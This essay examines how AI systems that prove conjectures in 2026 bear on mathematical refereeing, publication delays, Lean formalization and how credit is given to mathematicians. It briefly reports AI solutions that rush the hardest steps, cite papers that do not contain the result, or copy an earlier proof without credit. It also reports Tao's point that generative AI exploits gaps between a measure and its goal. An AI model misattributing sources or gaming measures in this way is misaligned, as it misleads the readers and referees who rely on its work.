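# The role of the mathematician when AI can settle conjectures: peer review, publication speed and professional identity

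## How mathematicians proved, checked and published results before AI

Mathematicians settle questions about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects by proving things. For about a century, they have used refereed journals to record their proofs and much of the credit for them. In 2026 AI systems began to prove statements that people had failed to prove for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mathematicians now disagree about what work this leaves for them, whether the journals can cope, and how the profession should divide credit, jobs and training. The system now under strain is slower, more informal and much younger than its reputation suggests.

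### From conjecture to textbook

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people believe to be true but nobody has proved or disproved. Once proved, it becomes a theorem. In principle, a proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows logically from the ones before. But mathematicians write for other specialists and leave out steps they expect those readers to fill in, often marking the gaps with phrases like "it is easy to see that", because a proof with every step written out would be too long for anyone to take in. Papers in most sciences report on work done elsewhere, such as in a laboratory, but in mathematics "the paper *is* the research", as *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (2020) puts it. A reader with the right training and enough patience can, at least in theory, check the result by reading the paper.

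Many authors first post a preprint, a version of the paper that no journal has reviewed yet. Mathematicians mostly use arXiv, a server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg set up in 1991. Posting there lets an author establish priority (credit for being the first to prove a result) without waiting for a journal. In a 2011 survey cited by Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013), 81% of mathematicians had posted to arXiv at some point, but only 30% did so regularly.

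The author also submits the paper to a journal, whose editor looks for a referee, an expert and usually an unpaid volunteer, who judges whether the journal should publish it. In *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023), the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen draws on interviews with 95 editors and publishers, most of them from well-regarded journals in pure mathematics. At the top journals, the editor first asks a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the result, if the proofs are right, is good enough for the journal. One editor expected people to spend between one and five minutes on it. Only after a favourable answer does the editor ask somebody else, often younger and less busy, to check the proofs. Editors took up this practice in the early 2000s, when submissions were growing but the number of suitable experts was not. Most rejected papers fail because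 the editor's advisers don't find them interesting enough, so a rejection often doesn't show whether the proof works.

The referee who does check the proofs sends back a report listing misprints, objections and requests for more detail. The author revises, sometimes two or three times, and the editor decides. If the result is useful, other people simplify, generalize and teach it. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), calls the last stage canonicalization, in which a theorem acquires "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks. He considers this the slowest and most valuable part of the process.

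### How long publication takes

Larivière and colleagues matched arXiv preprints from 1995 to 2011 with their published versions. The average gap between posting and journal publication was more than a year in mathematics and less than half a year in physics. These figures are only a rough guide to the journals' own delay, because they are old and count from the day the author posted the preprint, which may not be the day of submission. The journals' rules also suggest long waits. Under guidelines that the American Mathematical Society (2005) adopted for its editors, they should write to the author with an explanation if they have reached no decision after 12 months. Accepted papers may then wait again, since some journals have had backlogs of more than a year. In *The publishing delay in scholarly peer reviewed journals*, Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon measured the time from submission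 to publication for 2,700 papers across many fields, and found averages of nine months in chemistry and 18 in business and economics.

Reading a proof is hard work. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours per paper, compared with reported times of two to six hours in other disciplines. One interviewee called 50 hours "not unusual", and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks.

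Ten hours of reading accounts for little of a year's delay. Much of the rest is waiting, and *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) lists four causes: editors have to find referees, referees put off the work, papers go through rounds of revision, and finished papers join a production queue. In mathematics, finding referees can cause the longest delay, because for some papers perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details. Meanwhile, a dissertation or a job application may depend on the outcome.

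### What referees check

Most editors ask for only one technical report because they think a second would waste scarce effort. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, found that referees seldom read a paper line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, then turn to the point where earlier attempts failed. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because that was where the difficulty had to be. Parts that look routine get less attention. Another interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and "simply believed the second part".

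An author's reputation also affects how closely other mathematicians check a proof. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who found errors in his own work years after publishing it, concluded that hardly anyone checks a difficult technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments known to be correct (quoted in *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?*). Greiffenhagen's editors mostly defended checking trusted authors less closely. They said that authors are responsible for the correctness of their papers, and that the system would break down if every paper got as much scrutiny as a newcomer's.

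Referees rarely find a fatal mistake. Much more often they find a gap, a place where they cannot see how the author got from one line to the next. Usually the author can fill it. In *Accepted proofs* (2023), an analytic number theorist observes that many referees say they do not need to see the revision. Now and then a gap cannot be filled, and occasionally nobody can tell whether it can. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that both thought was wrong, but neither could find the error.

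The overall amount of checking is disputed. When Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed 13 editors in 2010, only about half expected a referee to check every detail of a proof. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2008 that many, and he thought most, papers in refereed journals are not refereed. This was an opinion, not a count, but quite a few of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed believed something similar about lower-ranked journals.

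Few studies have counted actual errors. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 84 reviews of published papers by one unusually careful reader, the algebraist George Bergman. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport judged that 28 of them reported an error and that in 11 the stated result itself was wrong. The reviews come from one reader in one field, and Lamport had to guess which slips were misprints. Joseph Grcar, writing in the *Notices* in 2013, found that mathematics is not notably freer of error than other disciplines, but its journals publish very few corrections. These findings suggest that a fair number of wrong proofs remain uncorrected in the literature. Most of them probably do little damage. Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought serious mistakes were rare. They said that such mistakes usually surface when somebody tries to use the result, and that the authors themselves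 are the most likely to notice them. Nearly all the interviewees still wanted to keep refereeing. One said that it "adds a bit of certainty" and means that at least one person has read the paper.

Compulsory refereeing is also recent. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), an unrefereed paper by a forensic psychiatrist, traces the history, drawing on historians such as Melinda Baldwin. The first learned journals appeared in 1665 and printed what their editors chose. The Royal Society began to commission written reports only in the 1830s, and the first two referees disagreed. For a century afterwards, editors treated outside reports as optional. In 1936 the editor of *Physical Review* sent a paper of Einstein's to an anonymous specialist, and Einstein indignantly withdrew it. *Nature* did not require referee reports for every paper until 1973.

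### Publication without acceptance, and acceptance without publication

The checking of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows refereeing at its best. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, and one of the referees, Nick Katz, spent the summer emailing him questions. Wiles could answer most of them easily, but he could not answer one, which exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the flaw when he attended Wiles's earlier lectures on the same material. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the argument about a year later, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the two resulting papers in May 1995. As Fukui points out, these circumstances were exceptional, because few papers get the best possible readers with the whole profession watching.

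In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted three preprints containing a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, according to which the three-dimensional sphere is the only finite three-dimensional space without edges in which every loop can shrink to a point. He never submitted them to a journal. Mathematicians came to accept the proof through the work of several teams, which spent years writing long accounts that checked his arguments and filled in the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott's *Notes on Perelman's papers* came out in 2008. One of the accounts led to a quarrel over who deserved credit. Perelman declined both the Fields Medal and the million-dollar prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered for the problem.

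In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. For whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c, the conjecture limits how large c can be compared with the product of the distinct primes dividing a, b and c. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that the argument had a gap at Corollary 3.12, which they thought no small modification could close. Mochizuki rejected their reading. In 2021 his institute's journal published the papers. Although he is its chief editor, a special committee that excluded him made the decision. The argument therefore passed refereeing, but most number theorists do not believe it is a proof. Refereeing could not resolve the dispute, because each side thought the other had failed to understand.

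### Formal proofs

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations. After years of work, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reportedly said they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat.

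By then Hales had started a project, Flyspeck, to turn the whole argument into a formal proof, which is written in a computer language so that a program can check every step, including those a human author would leave out. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. It contains a small program, the kernel, that accepts or rejects the finished proof. The rest of the system can be large and unreliable, because no proof is accepted until the kernel has checked it. Flyspeck finished in August 2014, about 11 years after it began, and removed the remaining one per cent of doubt.

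Mathematicians now use Lean more than any other proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura began developing it in 2013, and its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on. To check a theorem in Lean, somebody must first write a formal statement of it in Lean's language. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, can then confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people must judge whether that statement means what they intend.

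Scholze tested Lean in December 2020 by asking its users to verify a theorem of his own that he was unsure of, and they finished in July 2022. In late 2023, Tao and collaborators took only weeks to formalize a newly proved result, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. But these were special efforts, and when Greiffenhagen published his study in 2023, mathematicians still did not ordinarily verify their papers by computer.

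### What a proof is for

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it, and that formal derivation has little to do with that trust.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn were worried about standards. In a 1993 article on what they called "theoretical mathematics", they examined the growing exchange between mathematics and theoretical physics and proposed that authors clearly label speculative results and keep them apart from rigorously proved ones. The proposal drew many replies, including one from Michael Atiyah, who disliked its authoritarian tone.

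William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) is the reply that people still quote. Thurston denied that the reliability of mathematics comes mainly from formal checking. He also argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only a means to it. In a passage that Tao quotes, he measured success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics. A formal proof provides the firm line that Jaffe and Quinn wanted between what is proved and what is not, but by Thurston's measure, one that nobody can follow achieves very little until somebody explains it.

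## How AI shortens the path from an idea to a finished paper

A mathematician turns a question into a finished paper by searching the literature, testing examples, finding a proof and writing it up. A few mathematicians then formalize the proof. By late 2026, AI systems could do some version of all these steps, often within a day. It is harder to say how often they succeed and how much correction their work needs, because most of the evidence comes from AI companies' announcements of their own results.

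The best independent evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which four mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that their colleagues have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues tested four systems on ten problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got one prompt per problem. The other three systems were harnesses built by university teams: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), the Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). A harness is a program that calls a model many times to split up a problem and check the work. The organizers ran every system themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions much as referees would, without knowing which system had produced each one.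 At least two experts read each solution, and it passed if it needed at most minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution.

### Searching the literature

A mathematician first needs to know whether somebody else has already answered the question, and AI models can be very good at finding out. In one impressive literature search, GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős problems, had not known about the papers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

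While choosing problems, First Proof's organizers had contributors try each candidate on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. One contributor withdrew a problem because an AI search had found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

The systems also miss connections. Problem 3 of the second batch asked when a weighted sum of random yes-or-no outcomes is likely enough to reach its average. The contributors' main idea was to link this to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which others had already partly proved. ProofCouncil arrived at what was essentially a case of that conjecture but did not recognize it, so it missed a known theorem that would have answered the question for all very small probabilities. Its solution passed anyway, because the mathematics was correct and partly new. *Danus* (2026), which describes another system of several AI agents, reports a milder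 fault. Danus tends to use references that are good enough for a proof when others would make it simpler, and in one case a human expert had to point this out.

A person still has to judge whether a result is new and whose work it builds on. Nobody has good data on how long this takes, with or without AI.

### Testing examples

Mathematicians usually test a conjecture on particular cases before trying to prove it, since a single counterexample disproves it. Some of the best-known AI results are such counterexamples. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Anthropic's model Claude Fable later found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician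 Max Weinreich points out that people can easily check that counterexample by hand but have much more trouble seeing where it came from.

Two First Proof problems allow a rough comparison between AI systems and people. Problem 7 asked whether a certain space, built from ways of pairing up letters in a word, can always shrink to a point. Its contributors spent two or three hours trying to prove a step towards "yes" before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately. Problem 1 asked whether an algebraic structure with an unusual combination of properties exists, and its contributors took several days to find one. ProofCouncil passed both, at a computing cost of $44 and $49. Momus went wrong on Problem 1 by trying to prove that no such structure exists, and it submitted a complete argument for that false statement. People also start by trying to prove the wrong answer, but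 they usually notice after a while.

### Finding a proof

The time spent searching for a proof has shrunk the most. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked through nine of the second-batch problems in 5.8 hours, averaging just under 40 minutes each. The contributors' time estimates for the batch range from a few hours to four or five months. Problem 5 asked whether a system described by an equation for heat flow with random noise can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. Three mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to solve it, and they thought they had needed the right mix of people. One AI system solved it within the time limit by a different route, which impressed the referees.

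However, a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether the systems can solve it. For about two weeks, Larry Guth had spent a third of his working time on Problem 4. No system made substantial progress on it, although ProofCouncil used $951 of computing on it, more than on any other problem. The systems did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. Three of them solved Problem 2 by adapting the proof of an earlier theorem by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew that proof would do the same fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might work on the problem for years.

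Extra computing helps but costs more. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the ProofCouncil harness solved six of the nine problems its team analysed, at roughly $350 per problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved four of them at about $12 per problem, roughly one-thirtieth of the cost.

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary research. The ten problems were probably harder than most problems of their length, because the organizers had checked that several public models could not solve them in half an hour. But they were also short, and they came with a guarantee that a proof existed, which a mathematician working on an open question does not have.

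The systems improved quickly. In October, First Proof (2026) published results for a third batch of problems, which had human proofs of up to 12 pages and carried a penalty for wrong answers. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 in total, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, solved seven for $36. In the second batch, each had solved two fewer problems at a higher cost. Between them, the systems in the third batch solved all ten problems. The only entrant using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, solved none and cost about $2,000. If that gap lasts, mathematicians who cannot afford the companies' best models will be at a disadvantage.

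OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October 2026, posted 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results each took a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. They also report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%, and that 78 of the results are counterexamples.

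OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken the argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Seventeen out of 722 is not many, but people had had only four days to read the manuscripts.

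People still choose the problems and state them precisely. Sometimes they also have to help with the proof. In one test case, Danus could not find the right approach until an expert gave it a hint.

### Writing the paper

After finding a convincing proof, a mathematician still has to write it up as a paper. Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli, who contributed Problem 10 to First Proof, thought that a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student would need two or three weeks to work out the proof and write it up in full detail. Each AI system had to find its solution and deliver it as a finished document within the same 24 hours.

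In July 2026 Ronnie Cheng, Shurui Liu and Guoxiong Gao reported a more striking test. Cheng had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics that studies an abstract form of independence. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the problem to Danus, which had no access to the paper. According to Weinreich's summary of their report, Danus solved the problem with a proof equivalent to Cheng's. Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, regards this as the point at which a machine could produce the kind of dense, specialized paper that makes up most of the research literature.

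This was only one paper, though, and Cheng had already found a question that was worth a paper and had an answer within reach. The experiment did not test that part of the work. It shows that a system can go from a well-posed question to a manuscript, but not how often the same system would fail on such questions.

*Danus* describes a system whose agents record established facts in a shared graph and whose verifier checks what they write. When a first draft misstated a key lemma (a smaller result used in the main proof), the verifier rejected the draft and the system repaired it. Human experts still had to correct citations and confusing notation.

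First Proof's referees had harsher complaints. The solutions often covered routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. Two of the passing solutions to Problem 2 closely followed Schwartz's earlier paper, including the labels on the diagrams' points and lines, without citing it. The organizers thought a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately if a person had submitted it. They passed both because they had decided to grade mainly on correctness, so "seven out of ten" counts correct proofs, considerably fewer of which were publishable as papers.

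Citations had improved by the third batch, but reviewers still found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition. At present, the systems produce a full draft almost as soon as they have a proof, but a person who knows the field has to add the missing citations and explain the difficult steps. That can take a while, especially for someone who did not find the proof.

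### Turning the proof into a formal one

Until recently this was the slowest step. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, for instance, took about 11 years.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, working largely on their own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a multi-year human effort to formalize the theorem since 2024. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he explained that the agents had formalized a 1995 account of Wiles's original argument, while he was working on a more modern proof. The two tasks were therefore not quite the same, but the difference in speed is still enormous. In November Martin and colleagues (2026) reported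 in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result with more general tools.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is an even bigger job. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. On 26 October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a formal proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

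Both projects started from proofs that people had already written and studied for decades. New AI proofs lack that history, and their formalization is less complete. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October results on 10 October, and a November post on Xena gives about 45%. Someone still has to read the arguments for more than half of the results. Lean's kernel would have rejected a sign error like the one behind the three withdrawals.

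People still have to check that each formal statement means the same as the original problem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the kernel accepts the proof. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed this for the October release. The check can be quick. The formal statement of one of the most important results in the release, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is only nine lines long.

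### What the announcements leave out

Tao warns that most public evidence about AI in mathematics has a severe reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much people helped, what the computing cost, or how close the problem was to something already in the literature. Readers cannot calculate a success rate from a list of solved problems unless they also know the number of attempts.

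OpenAI's earlier release of ten results, at the start of August, had this problem. The company said that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in tokens (the units of text by which it charges for a model's work), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that there was no information on how many problems had cost money without being solved. He also took $2,000 to be the price of each result, which is ten times OpenAI's figure.

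In October, after consulting an advisory group of mathematicians, OpenAI disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. The 372 problems were about 9% of that total, and full solutions about 6%. The three hours of computing is an average for the results and excludes failed attempts. If a failed attempt took as much computing as a successful one, the total computing per result was nearly 11 times higher. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The theorem about the zeta function, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and may have taken far more computing than the average.

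Independent tests with a fixed list of problems avoid some of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *About FrontierMath* that such a list supplies the missing "denominator", the number of problems attempted. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each tried 68 conjectures of Erdős. GPT-6 Astra proved one and disproved another, and the other four models resolved none. Nearly all of Astra's failed attempts used their full budget, costing $545 to $572 each and more than $35,000 in total. Astra's 3% success rate is not directly comparable with the 9% in OpenAI's release because the problems, models and budgets differed.

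Weinreich objects that First Proof took money from companies whose products it was testing, and that some of this money went to the referees as research funding. The donations came without conditions and the referees did not know whose solutions they were reading, so the money probably did not favour any one company. It might have made the referees more lenient towards AI in general, although their reports do not read that way.

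A 9% success rate would be poor for a mathematician who could try only a few problems a year, but it gives a company that can try 4,000 about 360 new results at once. Reporting bias is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will solve any particular problem, but not a reason for journals to expect fewer papers.

### Which stages are still slow

First Proof also shows that reading solutions now takes longer than producing them. The four systems produced their 39 solutions in less than a day. Thirty experts then met for two days to read them, even though the papers were short and the experts had agreed in advance to set aside all other work.

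In the table below, the times come from different problems, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Stage | Before AI | With AI in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | No good timings | Useful finds in First Proof's pre-tests, which had a 30-minute limit | Judge what is new and who deserves credit |
| Testing examples | Hours to days for two First Proof problems | Less than a day, including the write-up | Choose the question and make sense of the example |
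| Finding a proof | Hours to five months for First Proof problems; decades for famous conjectures | About 40 minutes for a single query, up to 24 hours for a harness; many attempts fail | Choose and state the problem; sometimes give a hint |
| Writing the paper | Up to two or three weeks, including the proof, for one First Proof problem | A draft within the same run | Add missing citations and explain the hard steps |
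| Formalizing the proof | Weeks to 11 years | 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem; 24 days for finite simple groups | Check that the formal statement means what it should |
| Refereeing | Eight to ten hours of reading, after a long wait | No clear gain; 30 experts took two days over 39 short solutions | Nearly all of it |
| Journal publication | More than a year after the preprint, on average | No sign of a gain | Find referees, revise and decide |
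| Canonicalization | Years or decades | Still slow, according to Tao | Find the right proof and put it in textbooks |

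## The view that credit should move from proving theorems to explaining them

Because AI has sped up proving much more than refereeing or canonicalization, some mathematicians who accept AI think the profession should stop rewarding people mainly for proving theorems. Terence Tao makes this case most carefully in his August 2026 essay, which grew out of a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, had reached a similar conclusion in April through a more personal argument.

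### Tao's working hypothesis

People usually argue about what AI will be able to do in mathematics and what mathematicians want from mathematics at the same time. Tao sets the first question aside by adopting the working hypothesis that, reasonably soon, AI tools will be able to do a reasonable fraction of research-level tasks, with reasonable success, quality, supervision and cost. Tao asks readers only to consider what would follow, not to like the hypothesis or even believe it. The argument doesn't depend on the exact meaning of "reasonable". Since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Tao's hypothesis has needed little defence, at least for solving problems.

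Tao then lists what mathematicians are trying to do. They try to solve problems, develop theories and techniques, and understand the world. They also try to sustain a community, train successors who will choose the subject's future directions, add to a shared body of knowledge, and make things of lasting beauty. Tao knows of no official list of these goals, and mathematicians could manage without one because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Someone working on a hard problem would invent a technique, and others would gather around it, teach it, write textbooks about it and sometimes apply it elsewhere. A department that hired people for solving problems therefore also got much of the other work it needed.

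Relying on one goal to stand in for the others runs into Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first observed in monetary policy and Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this problem. First, generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. Second, AI companies profit from achievements they can demonstrate, quote and benchmark, such as solved problems. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) adds that publication counts in mathematics had already stopped being a good measure in this way. With AI, the scale is new, and the party optimizing the measure now also sells it.

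### From one goal to five stages

Tao tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem-solving, to show how much the old goals left unsaid. His first attempt is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. This was inadequate even before AI because it rewards wrong answers, and every mathematician with a public email address receives purported proofs of famous conjectures. Tao therefore revises the goal to solving problems and verifying the solutions. Formal proofs help a great deal with verification, since their correctness does not depend on the author's reputation or diligence.

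But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, including the people who prompted the system that found it. By August, Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems and similar sites held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but experts had not volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and several submitters had said they were not qualified to do so. The third version of the goal therefore adds clear communication.

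Even a clear paper does nothing for its field unless other mathematicians explain the result, absorb it and use it in their own work, a process Tao calls digestion. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts. AI systems are poor at this, and companies keep the workings of their best models secret. Authors and their tools cannot bring about acceptance by themselves. Much of that work now falls to editors and referees, who get little credit for it. Tao would let software reject submissions with missing attributions or incoherent writing, much as plagiarism checkers do now, but he believes journals still need human referees.

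The single goal has become five stages, of which only the first was ever an explicit goal: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting the community to accept it, and building it into the standard theory. The fourth revision adds the last stage, called canonicalization.

If AI speeds up the early stages of mathematical work and nothing else changes, a backlog forms at each later stage. Proofs arrive faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs arrive faster than anyone can write them up readably. Referees receive more well-written proofs than they can handle, and too many pass review for anyone to put them all into definitive form. Tao calls this proof abundance, or "proof indigestion". Journals, priority rules, hiring criteria and prizes all date from a time when proofs were scarce. Tao wants mathematicians to care less about who proved something first and more about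 exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization.

Collas likewise argues that faster proofs do not make people understand faster, so the gap between the proofs that exist and what people understand grows. As a precedent, he cites foliation theory, a branch of geometry in which Thurston proved theorems so quickly that other researchers left within a couple of years, although plenty remained to be discovered.

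There is already some evidence that understanding and explaining proofs deserves credit. In Quanta Magazine's recorded panel discussion *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that about a week after OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane, people used ideas from it to settle the sum-product problem, which he called completely unrelated. They could do this because they understood the AI system's argument, not because they knew that the conjecture was false. This is only one case, and people took up the argument quickly, whereas Tao is concerned about results that nobody gets round to reading.

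### Friction and the expert talk

Tao's hypothesis predicts that AI will get much better at exposition too, but he argues that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, the parts they found hard usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that has clearly been rewritten several times. Tao calls these traces natural friction. They show readers where to slow down and pass on knowledge that specialists rarely write down. An AI system that smooths everything equally removes these signals along with the typos and awkward phrasing, so the text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

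Tao's evidence for this is his own copy of a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he went looking for more of them. But Tao is only one reader, and a very unusual one. Many others presumably gave up on Bourgain, and a smoother text might have helped them more. The more modest claim that readers need to know which steps are hard is easier to accept. First Proof's referees made a similar point when they complained about the AI solutions they read.

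Tao also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can show convincingly that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

Two pieces of work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, illustrate the distinction the rule would make. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that OpenAI announced on 8 September that solutions of the three-dimensional equations can break down in finite time. About ten thousand software agents had produced the proof in 88 hours, with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote, shortly afterwards, nobody had publicly said that they had read it all. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the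 same problem for a year, also with machine assistance, and Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in half an hour on the telephone. Both teams used AI heavily, so the rule would separate them by whether somebody can answer questions about the work, rather than by whether a machine helped produce it.

Gamburd also observes that publication used to announce a result, identify the people behind it and show that they understood it, all at once. Tao's rule would require a separate test of that understanding, now that a paper no longer guarantees it.

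The rule would keep some correct and useful theorems out of the journals. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. On that view, a verified answer is worth having before anybody can lecture on it. The two positions are compatible if authors post such proofs publicly and journals wait for an explanation. But the rule would then mostly affect mathematicians who need publications to get jobs, since AI companies can announce results without a journal.

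### Bessis and the theorem economy

Bessis left research more than 15 years ago and started a machine-learning company. He uses "theorem economy" to mean a profession that rewards people mainly for the theorems they prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he begins his case against this system with two of his own results.

He thinks his best theorem is one he never wrote up. It came to him in Lausanne while he was preparing his last invited conference talk, and he put it at the bottom of the final slide as an informal remark. He hoped some younger mathematician would write it up, but by announcing the result he had claimed the credit, so nobody else had much reason to do the work.

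David Bessis's second-best theorem appears in a preprint on Garside categories, a specialized topic in algebra, and takes only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. A full account needed hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries, which Bessis could not face writing, so he never submitted the paper. A 700-page book by other people later supplied much of what was missing. One of his new definitions also allowed him to solve a classical conjecture about finite complex reflection groups, and that solution made his reputation. Bessis calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

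This is one man's account of his own career, but it is hardly self-serving, since he plays down the work that made his name. Other mathematicians describe something similar. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who said that the main difficulty in writing one of his major papers was "(by far) not giving the proofs, but finding the definitions".

According to Bessis, the profession gave mathematicians no credit for definitions and held exposition against them. G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge number theorist, called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Yet Bessis thinks the theorem economy worked well for a long time. Whether somebody has proved a theorem is fairly objective, which leaves less room for favouritism. Proving theorems was also so hard that people could rarely solve a big conjecture without inventing new concepts, so a solution was good evidence of new concepts. AI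 breaks this link because it can solve a problem without producing any ideas that other people can use.

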